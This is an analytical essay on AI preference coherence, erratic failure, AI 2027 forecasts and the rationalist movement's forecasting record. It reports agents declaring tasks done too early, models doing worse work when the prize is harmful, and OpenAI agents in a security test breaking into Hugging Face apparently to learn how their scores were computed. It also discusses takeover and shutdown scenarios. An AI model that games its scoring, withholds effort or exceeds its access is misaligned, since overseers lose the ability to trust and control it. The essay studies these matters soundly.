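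Some failures might also be preferential gaps. If a model has no preference between religious freedom and economic growth, offering slightly more religious freedom needn't create a preference. The model still has to answer "A" or "B", so its answers may look contradictory. The experiment provides no way to distinguish this from confusion. Ajayi and colleagues, however, found less consistency on religion and personal freedom than on saving lives, and religion and personal freedom are where one would expect gaps if the models had learned from people who disagree.

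### What averaging can hide

In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models, including GPT-5.2, which of two moral violations was worse. The violations were of seven kinds, such as physical harm, disloyalty and unfairness. Each model judged twelve sets, with the options in both orders at each of six levels of severity. The researchers read the probability of each answer from the model's first word instead of asking many times.

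In 36 of the 60 sets, the model's majority choices fitted a single ranking, which would happen by chance in only about one set in 400. But the models followed the ranking at least 90% of the time on every pair in only 8 sets. Swapping the order of the two options changed the ranking, or the pattern of violations, in 26 of 30 cases. In one of these, physical harm went from the worst violation to the second least bad in Grok's ranking.

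When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over all twelve sets, four of the five models appeared to have a stable ranking, and the four rankings were nearly the same. For three of the models, the average ranking matched none of the rankings from the separate sets. Mazeika and colleagues also averaged over the order of the options, so they could have missed this kind of instability. Averaging is a reasonable way to remove a bias towards the first option, but an agent doing a task usually sees its options in one order, and we can't tell from an average what it will do then. Wasson and colleagues tested the models with reasoning turned off, and the same models might do better with it on.

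Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, suggest that a model may switch between several coherent rankings. Suppose it ranks three options x > y > z a third of the time, y > z > x another third, and z > x > y the rest. It will choose x over y, y over z, and z over x, each two-thirds of the time. Its average preferences therefore form a cycle even though each ranking is consistent, as can also happen when voters' rankings are combined by majority vote.

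Chawla and colleagues tested seven models on moral dilemmas, jokes, city populations and the half-lives of atoms. In nearly every case, they could rule out a single ranking with random noise as the explanation for a model's choices. A mixture of rankings often predicted the choices better. For the moral dilemmas, it took only one ranking to fit Gemma 4 31B's choices but about five to fit DeepSeek-R1 14B's. It also took about four to fit DeepSeek-R1 14B's choices about half-lives, which have correct answers, so some cycles in a model's choices may come from not knowing the facts rather than from conflicting values.

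Models also have difficulty stating preferences in money. If a model says that a traveller would pay $200 for one hotel room and $260 for another, it should also say that the traveller would find them equally attractive if the second cost $60 more. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked six models both kinds of question about flights, apartments and hotels, and found large inconsistencies that remained after averaging answers to repeated questions. However, the models were judging what a described person would want, which is different from having preferences of their own.

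By contrast, Huang and Diggans (2026) found in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* that nine models gave steady answers about air travel, restaurants and products when the researchers changed the wording or order. However, the models disagreed with one another, which fits poorly with Mazeika and colleagues' finding that capable models' preferences converge. The stability of everyday choices may also not extend to moral ones.

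### Do stated preferences affect what models do?

A ranking of outcomes matters more for safety if it guides behaviour. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first confirmed that seven models had coherent rankings, which predicted 94% of the choices held back for testing. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. If a model's work won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Other models judged the work without knowing which outcome was at stake.

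The work done for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, about what chance would produce. The models were able to do better, since work done after a direct appeal to make an effort won 76.8% of comparisons against work on the same task without the appeal. When the prize was something harmful, their work was worse, winning only 40.5% of the time against work with no stated prize.

This is a serious problem for anyone who treats a model's choices on a questionnaire as its goals. But the experiment only measured effort on short writing tasks. Developers want a model to work equally hard whoever benefits, and may have trained it to do so. The model might still follow its ranking when it has to choose between actions.

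Agents also have to keep pursuing a goal. *Push Your Agent* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they would continue until they had produced a required number of valid items. They often repeated work or declared too early that they had finished. In some settings, agents completed no tasks with standard control software, but completed between 25% and 50% with software that tracked the remaining work. So developers can make a system more persistent without changing the model inside it.

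*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) describes agents that manage a simulated hedge fund and must maximise its profits. Recent agents mostly kept to this goal under pressure. But when the researchers gave them the record of a weaker agent that had drifted from the goal, they often drifted too, so their persistence depended partly on what they had just read.

### The "hot mess"

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked in *The Hot Mess of AI* whether AI systems fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by behaving erratically. They split errors into bias and variance, as statisticians do when comparing simple rules with complicated ones. They call variance's share of the error "error-incoherence".

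Suppose the right answer is 100 and three systems each answer many times:

| Answers | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 90 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0% |
| 90 or 110, equally often | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| 94 or 102, equally often | 4 | 16 | 20 | 80% |

The researchers gave models science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually at least 30 times each. The models included Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. The longer a model reasoned or acted, the more its errors came from variance. This was partly because harder questions take longer, but the pattern also held when the researchers compared long and short attempts at the same question.

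Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions, but on the hardest questions their errors stayed as erratic or became more so. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks got larger, their bias fell much faster than their variance. They seemed to learn the goal sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

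Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their experiments are useful, but their measure does not support so strong a conclusion. As the third row of the table shows, a system can become much more accurate and still count as more incoherent than one that always gives the same wrong answer. The measure describes the kind of errors that remain and gives little indication of how often a capable system will act erratically.

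Errors from variance are also easier to remove. Averaging eight independent answers would reduce the third system's variance from 16 to 2 and its error-incoherence from 80% to 33%, without changing its bias. Hägele and colleagues confirmed with o4-mini that averaging works this way, but an agent often can't undo an action and try again. Giving models a larger reasoning budget also made most of them slightly less erratic, which agrees with what Ajayi and colleagues found for GPT-5.4.

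The tasks also had clear targets that developers wanted the models to reach. The researchers warn that if training rewards the wrong thing, the resulting bias could dominate once models become capable enough to stop making other errors. This is close to what Yudkowsky and Soares fear.

### What this means for AI risk

The experiments support a weaker claim than the argument about superintelligence makes. Language models have real patterns of preference, and early evidence showed these becoming more orderly with scale. But the patterns often change with the order of the options, and they don't always affect the model's work. None of the experiments offered models a series of trades to see how much they would lose, so the most direct prediction of the coherence arguments remains untested here.

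If capable systems do become coherent and pursue outcomes in the world, one with a slightly wrong goal could look reliable in tests and then pursue that goal in every copy at once. Running it again or averaging its answers wouldn't help, because the mistake would be the same each time. Developers would need to get the goal right or find a way to keep the system neutral about shutdown.

If capable systems stay erratic, people can worry less about a machine that patiently plans a takeover, but they should still worry about accidents. Agents that destroy something important once in every 10,000 tasks would cause about 100 such accidents in a million tasks. Some could be very large if the agents control power stations or laboratories. A person who wants to cause harm can also use an erratic system, as long as it succeeds often enough.

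An agent can also do damage on purpose without a single lasting goal, by pursuing an outcome for the length of one task. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a security test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) reported that about 700 agents joined the attack, and that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test calculated their scores.

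Companies will also combine models with software that checks their work and reminds them what to do next, as Cai and colleagues did. A collection of inconsistent models might then behave like a fairly consistent agent, which testing a model on its own would not reveal.

### Measurements that could settle the question

The most direct test would be a money pump. Researchers could give an agent computing time that it needs for a task, find options between which its choices form a cycle, and offer to swap one for the next in exchange for some of that time. If more capable agents lost less time without any training on such offers, this would support the claim that becoming more capable removes the inconsistencies that make an agent exploitable. Researchers could also check whether the agents protected themselves by settling on one ranking or, as Thornley suggests, by leaving some options unranked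 and refusing to trade back to something worse.

To find gaps in a model's preferences, researchers could let it answer "no preference", then slightly improve one option and ask again. An indifferent model should now choose the improved option, while a model with a gap might still have no preference. Researchers should keep reasoning turned on, report results separately for each order of the options and each wording of the question, and compare models of different sizes that were trained the same way.

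Utilities estimated from a questionnaire should also predict an agent's actions. Researchers could estimate the utilities from the agent's choices on the questionnaire, publish predictions of what it will do in long tasks, and then run the tasks. If the predictions failed, the utilities would be a poor guide to the agent's goals, however well they fitted its answers.

Finally, researchers could run the same long task a hundred times and record every departure from the instructions. If the agent departed from them in 30 runs, and in 25 of those it gained more access than its developers had allowed, the failures would have a common direction. If the departures had no common direction, they would look more like a hot mess. Repeating this with unrelated tasks would test the claim about shared subgoals, which implies that agents doing different work should try to gain the same kinds of access.

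## How good has the movement's judgement about AI been?

Some of the movement's claims about AI are old enough to check against what has happened. Claims with dates are the most useful, because people easily remember a vague warning as a prediction once something similar occurs. It also matters who made each claim, because rationalists have often disagreed with one another about AI, and professional forecasters, academic experts and company leaders have separate records.

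### Early warnings and early mistakes

When Yudkowsky published his chapter on biases and global risks in 2008, few AI researchers worried publicly that their work could cause human extinction. Rationalists made this risk their main concern long before the experts' statement of 2023, although Norbert Wiener had already raised the subject in a warning of 1960.

Some of the warnings were fairly specific. Theorists expected an agent like AIXI to take control of its own reward signal, and the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 seem to have been trying to find out how a test calculated their scores. In the LessWrong post *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) credits the community's best forecasters with predicting misaligned behaviour by conceptual reasoning, and the prediction about reward signals looks like an example. However, the theorists did not say when or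 how often such things would happen, and one attack can't show that most capable systems will seek power.

MIRI's early history is less flattering. In 2006, MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, was asking for money to create a self-improving AI itself. *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates* (Garfinkel, 2022) lists several forecasts by Yudkowsky that turned out to be wrong or overconfident. For example, he predicted that nanotechnology would soon wipe out humanity and that his own small team would be able to develop AGI before 2010.

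Yudkowsky was very young when he made these forecasts, and his website asks readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person. Garfinkel also calls the examples cherry-picked and doesn't claim they show that AI is safe. He wants people to be slower to take Yudkowsky's near-certainty of disaster on trust. That seems right, because someone who was once too sure of a different catastrophe could be making the same mistake again.

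### The debate of 2008

A fairer way to check a record is to score everything in one long document. In late 2008 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued on Overcoming Bias about how AI would arrive. They debated again in person in 2011, and MIRI collected the exchange in a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

"Foom" was Yudkowsky's word for a sudden, local jump in ability. He thought an AI would probably make itself far more intelligent than anything else in the world within weeks or hours. Hanson also expected machine intelligence to make the economy grow very fast, but he thought many AI systems, companies and people would improve together, with no single project leaving the rest behind.

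Neither Yudkowsky's view nor Hanson's has been conclusively tested, but both also made smaller claims. A LessWrong retrospective, *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, scores these claims by whose reader would have been more surprised by the next fifteen years.

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Who was closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was Cyc, a huge hand-built database of facts, a promising route to AI? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
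| Would AI arrive before computer copies of human brains? | Yes | Probably not | Yudkowsky |
| Could different AI systems easily share what they had learned? | No | Yes, as designs converged | Hanson |
| Would one project's improvements help the others much? | No | Yes | Hanson |
| Did progress depend much more on algorithms than on computing power? | Yes | No | Hanson |
| Could a good design do without most human knowledge? | Yes | No | Disputed |
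| Would a few deep insights be enough? | Yes | No, it would take many small ones | Disputed |

Yudkowsky's largest mistake was probably about computing power. He guessed that a mind about as intelligent as a human's could run on a 2008 desktop computer, and perhaps on one from 1996. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet started the deep-learning boom, largely because its creators used graphics chips to train a much bigger network than they otherwise could have. Over the next eight years, the computing power used for training doubled about every six months. Yudkowsky has since suggested that researchers needed so much only because they weren't clever enough to manage with less. He could be right, but nobody can check this until someone finds a method that needs much less computing power.

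He also expected two AI systems to store their ideas in effectively different languages, even if the same programmers had built both. But most developers settled on one kind of neural network, the transformer, and an improvement to it can help with speech, text and images. People can also combine two versions of an image generator by averaging the numbers inside them.

The dispute about human knowledge is harder to settle. In 2017 AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go better than any human without studying human games, and Yudkowsky took this as strong support for his view. Hanson answered that he had always allowed for narrow programs that learn quickly on their own. Language models are much more general than AlphaGo Zero, and companies train them on a large share of everything people have written. This fits Hanson's view better.

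Hanson comes out slightly ahead in the retrospective, but Yudkowsky thinks he himself did better. Yudkowsky has said that he argued in the debate for something like GPT-3, a simple system that could do many different things. The retrospective's writer couldn't find this claim in the text, although Yudkowsky did say that any AI with human-level ability in research would be able to learn many other jobs. The prediction was too vague to earn much credit, since two careful readers can't agree on what it was.

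Hanson's largest mistake was about brain emulations. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* points out that machine learning has advanced much faster than the technology for copying brains, which makes Hanson's picture of the future less relevant. Paul Christiano took over the case for gradual progress, and his version doesn't depend on emulations.

The two men also disagreed about method. Hanson wanted to rely on ideas that had already yielded successful predictions, such as economists' observation that new technologies begin in many forms and converge on a few. Yudkowsky drew new principles from human evolution and the differences between human and chimpanzee brains. Hanson's more ordinary approach did better on the questions about sharing and computing power. This is awkward for a movement that both men helped to found but that mostly followed Yudkowsky.

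Yudkowsky expected AI to need a few deep insights, which also made mathematical research look like the right preparation. MIRI's work on agent foundations has played almost no part in training current models, though its supporters can say that they were trying to make AI safe rather than to build it. Developers have also made their models safer mostly by other means, such as training on human judgements of a model's answers. Christiano led early work on that method at OpenAI, so people close to the movement did influence how companies train AI, but through experiments with neural networks.

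### What other forecasters expected

To judge whether rationalists foresaw more than other people, we need to know what other people expected. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes a large forecasting tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. It had two groups of participants: experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting events over short periods.

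The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had 169 participants and 172 questions. When the Forecasting Research Institute later checked the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the questions had answers, including four about AI. Three of the four concerned tests of language models: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (understanding long texts). The fourth asked when an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. Both groups had thought the actual outcomes were unlikely.

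| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Dividing the experts' probability for each outcome by the superforecasters' gives ratios of about 2.3, 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7. Faster AI progress makes all four outcomes more likely, so someone who was right about the general pace would probably do well on every question. The combined evidence in the experts' favour is therefore much closer in strength to a single ratio than to the product of all four, about 65 to 1, which would apply if the questions were independent.

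Over all 38 questions, which also covered climate technology and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. They did much better than members of the public, but individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that continued the existing trend. The more accurate forecasters were neither more nor less worried about human extinction. So the tournament gives little reason to trust either the worried or the unworried about the year 2100.

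The tournament did not score rationalists as a group, but it does show that expecting fast progress in AI was unusual in 2022, even among experts. Todd (2026) writes in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that most forecasters continued to underestimate progress over the eighteen months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's own forecast in March 2025 also underestimated progress, although critics at the time accused him of believing company hype.

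### AI 2027 at the end of 2026

The forecasts with the closest ties to the movement come from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. He posted *What 2026 Looks Like* on LessWrong in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. He predicted that chatbots would write out their reasoning in notes to themselves, that companies would spend over $100 million on a single training run, and that governments would restrict exports of AI chips. Nardo finds that Kokotajlo's technical forecasts mostly held up and that his political and cultural ones mostly didn't, though the chip controls are an exception.

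In April 2025 Kokotajlo published a more detailed scenario, *AI 2027*, with four co-authors, including Eli Lifland, a leading forecaster, and Thomas Larsen, who had done research at MIRI. Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more readable. The story follows OpenBrain, an imaginary American company whose AI systems do more and more of its research. In autumn 2027 the company has to decide whether to keep using an AI researcher that is better than any human but may be misaligned. The story has two endings, and superintelligence arrives in both. In one, people slow down first and keep control, and in the other, everyone dies. The authors considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, but each thought it would probably take longer.

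Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, compared the first part of the story with what happened. Averaged over their measures, progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted speed, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. They had expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software faults, to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annual revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Their graph of how long a coding task AI could complete contained an error, so the result for that measure depends heavily on whether the graph or the model behind it counts as the prediction. Progress was at 66% of the pace on the graph and 104% of the pace in a typical run of the model.

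Although AI progressed more slowly over the year than in the scenario, researchers found signs that AI was speeding up AI research, which is the scenario's central claim. For the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, METR's staff spent eleven weeks interviewing Anthropic's employees and studying its internal data. They estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

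Most of the public evidence comes from an index that combines many test results. Scores on it had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, or about 0.7 of the extra 0.9. Progress would then be about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's help.

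*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculates that this is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. It also surprised the forecasters. In August, the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November. Kokotajlo had become more cautious after publishing the scenario, and by early 2026 he didn't expect AI to automate coding fully until 2029. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved his estimate for a similar milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. So the original scenario now looks better than the revisions its authors made with more data.

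A doubling of overall progress is more dramatic than it sounds. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra, who works at METR but did not contribute to the assessment, explains why:

1. Models improve because companies use more computing power and because researchers find better methods. If only the second part speeds up, methods have to improve about two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
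2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, multiplying the work by four only doubles the rate of discovery. Methods that improve two to three times as fast therefore require four to nine times as much work.
3. Good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises the figure to perhaps ten.

Anthropic's staff say informally that AI makes them about twelve times as productive, which is close to Cotra's estimate. But people can badly misjudge how much AI helps them. In an earlier METR trial, experienced programmers thought AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower.

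The estimate for the whole company is uncertain too. Outsiders can't check it because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Including other developers' models lowers the figure from 1.9 to 1.4. If the true acceleration at Anthropic is only 1.3, AI would account for a speed-up of about 1.24. That is within the range of 1.15 to 1.3 that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected for the year, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Rationalists clearly had no single forecast to judge. Zvi Mowshowitz, a rationalist blogger, says the result did not surprise him and that he found it odd how many people it surprised, including METR.

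The assessment also bears on the old debate. Anthropic said it removed material that could help other AI developers go faster, which it would have no reason to do if one project's improvements were of little use to another, as Yudkowsky expected. Cotra's calculation also assumes that computing power limits how fast researchers can work. But AI now seems to be improving AI, mostly inside a few companies, and Yudkowsky thought this would matter most. The acceleration has taken about a year so far rather than weeks, but Cotra thinks it could compound very quickly.

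*AI 2027* has been less accurate about society than about AI itself. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises a check by *MIT Technology Review*, which found the forecasts for revenue, electricity use, data centres, coding and hacking largely correct. But *AI 2027* also predicted that the American stock market would rise 30% in 2026 and that 10,000 people would protest against AI in Washington, and neither happened. James Pethokoukis, a senior fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, said the promised productivity gains had not arrived either. These errors matter because the story's endings depend on what governments, companies and the public do as well as on how capable the models become.

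### Helping to build what they feared

Some rationalists think the movement made AI more dangerous by drawing attention to it. DeepMind's founders approached the investor Peter Thiel around the 2010 Singularity Summit, a conference that MIRI organised under its earlier name, and he became one of the company's first backers. In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding and been critical to the decision to start OpenAI.

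Effective altruists and people close to them also provided money. Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had long donated to MIRI, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI and wanted to give safety more weight. Many people who worried about AI went to work at these companies, partly because they hoped to make them more careful.

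Yudkowsky has since said that the launch of OpenAI badly damaged humanity's chances of survival. Salamon holds a similar but milder view, that rationalists have tended to help AI companies. If they are right, the movement failed to foresee how people would react to its message. Someone who hears that AI could become the most powerful technology in history may decide to stay away from it or to build it before anyone less responsible does.

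The mistaken belief that projects would not share improvements made this worse. If discoveries stayed inside the project that made them, a careful company could get ahead without helping its rivals much. But discoveries spread, so an additional company at the frontier gives its competitors ideas and a reason to hurry.

In the movement's defence, it did not invent deep learning. AlexNet came from a university laboratory, and demand for better chips and software would have attracted investors to AI anyway. DeepMind's founders wanted to build AGI before they met Thiel. Altman was answering a fierce critic of his company and may have enjoyed giving that critic the credit. The same network of people also produced METR, whose staff got access to internal data that a less worried company might have refused to share. Nobody can say by how many months the movement sped up or slowed AI development,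 but Altman's account makes it hard to believe it had no effect.

### Why this is weak evidence about method

Suppose the movement is equally likely to have a sound way of thinking or to be simply prone to alarm. A sound movement might have a 60% chance of worrying about AI early, because the evidence was thin at the time and sensible people could easily miss it. An alarm-prone movement might have a 40% chance, because it would worry about many things and AI is an obvious candidate. The movement did worry early, which multiplies the odds that it is sound by 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5 and raises the probability from 50% to only 60%.

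The mistakes also count as evidence. Suppose a sound movement had a 30% chance of being as wrong as Yudkowsky was about how people would build AI, and an alarm-prone one had a 50% chance. Then the odds that the movement is sound fall from 1.5 to 0.9, a probability of about 47%. Readers may prefer other numbers, but they would get a confident answer only if they assumed that one kind of movement was very unlikely to do what this one did.

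More predictions would help if they were independent. Ten successes that each multiplied the odds by 1.5 would raise them to about 58 to 1. But most of the movement's successes follow from one belief, that AI would become very capable sooner than most people thought. Someone could have reached this belief through careful reasoning or by reading a lot of science fiction. Company leaders also forecast recent progress well, but few rationalists would conclude that they therefore reason well about risk.

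Judging the movement's record also involves a selection problem, since we are discussing the movement partly because AI became important. A group that had worried just as early about a technology that came to nothing would have few critics or defenders today, and nobody would count it when working out how often such groups are right.

### Forecasts that would tell us more

The best forecasts to register now are those on which the movement and other people disagree sharply and that will have clear answers in a few years. Lifland and colleagues all expect that, without a deliberate slowdown, a company will probably have an AI system in 2027 that could replace all its human researchers. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028. By contrast, the Forecasting Research Institute gives a 26% chance of a "fast year" of AI progress driven by automated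 research by the end of 2027. These are different events, so the two groups should agree on one definition and one judge.

For example, suppose one group gave an event a 70% probability and the other gave it 26%. If the event happened, the odds would shift by a factor of 2.7 in favour of the first group. If it didn't, they would shift by a factor of about 2.5 in favour of the second. Either result would be stronger evidence than the movement's early concern about AI, at least with the numbers above.

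Some of the tournament's questions will also have answers by 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. In 2022 the superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%, so a "yes" would favour the experts by 9 to 1, while a "no" would favour the superforecasters only slightly.

But someone who is right about the speed of AI progress can still be wrong about the danger. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Paul Christiano, who used to argue for gradual progress, now thinks an AI takeover is possible within six to twelve months. Without a probability, this forecast is hard to score if no takeover happens, and if one does, people may not survive to score it. People who expect a catastrophe therefore need to say what they expect to see beforehand.

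Yudkowsky, Hanson and others could register probabilities for questions such as these, with a named judge for each:

- By the end of 2028, will an AI agent keep itself running for a week on computers outside its developer's control while the developer is trying to stop it?
- If a developer trains its agents not to seek access they don't need, will its next generation of models do so more often than the last in tests that neither generation has seen?
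- At the end of 2028, will the leading company's best model be at least a year ahead of the best model from any other company?

On the first two, someone who thinks current methods can't control capable AI should give much higher probabilities than someone who thinks ordinary engineering will fix the problem. The third returns to the 2008 debate between Yudkowsky and Hanson. Yudkowsky's original view implies that a self-improving project should pull far ahead, while Hanson's implies that its rivals should keep up. The judge would need access to unreleased models, because companies may stop releasing their best ones.
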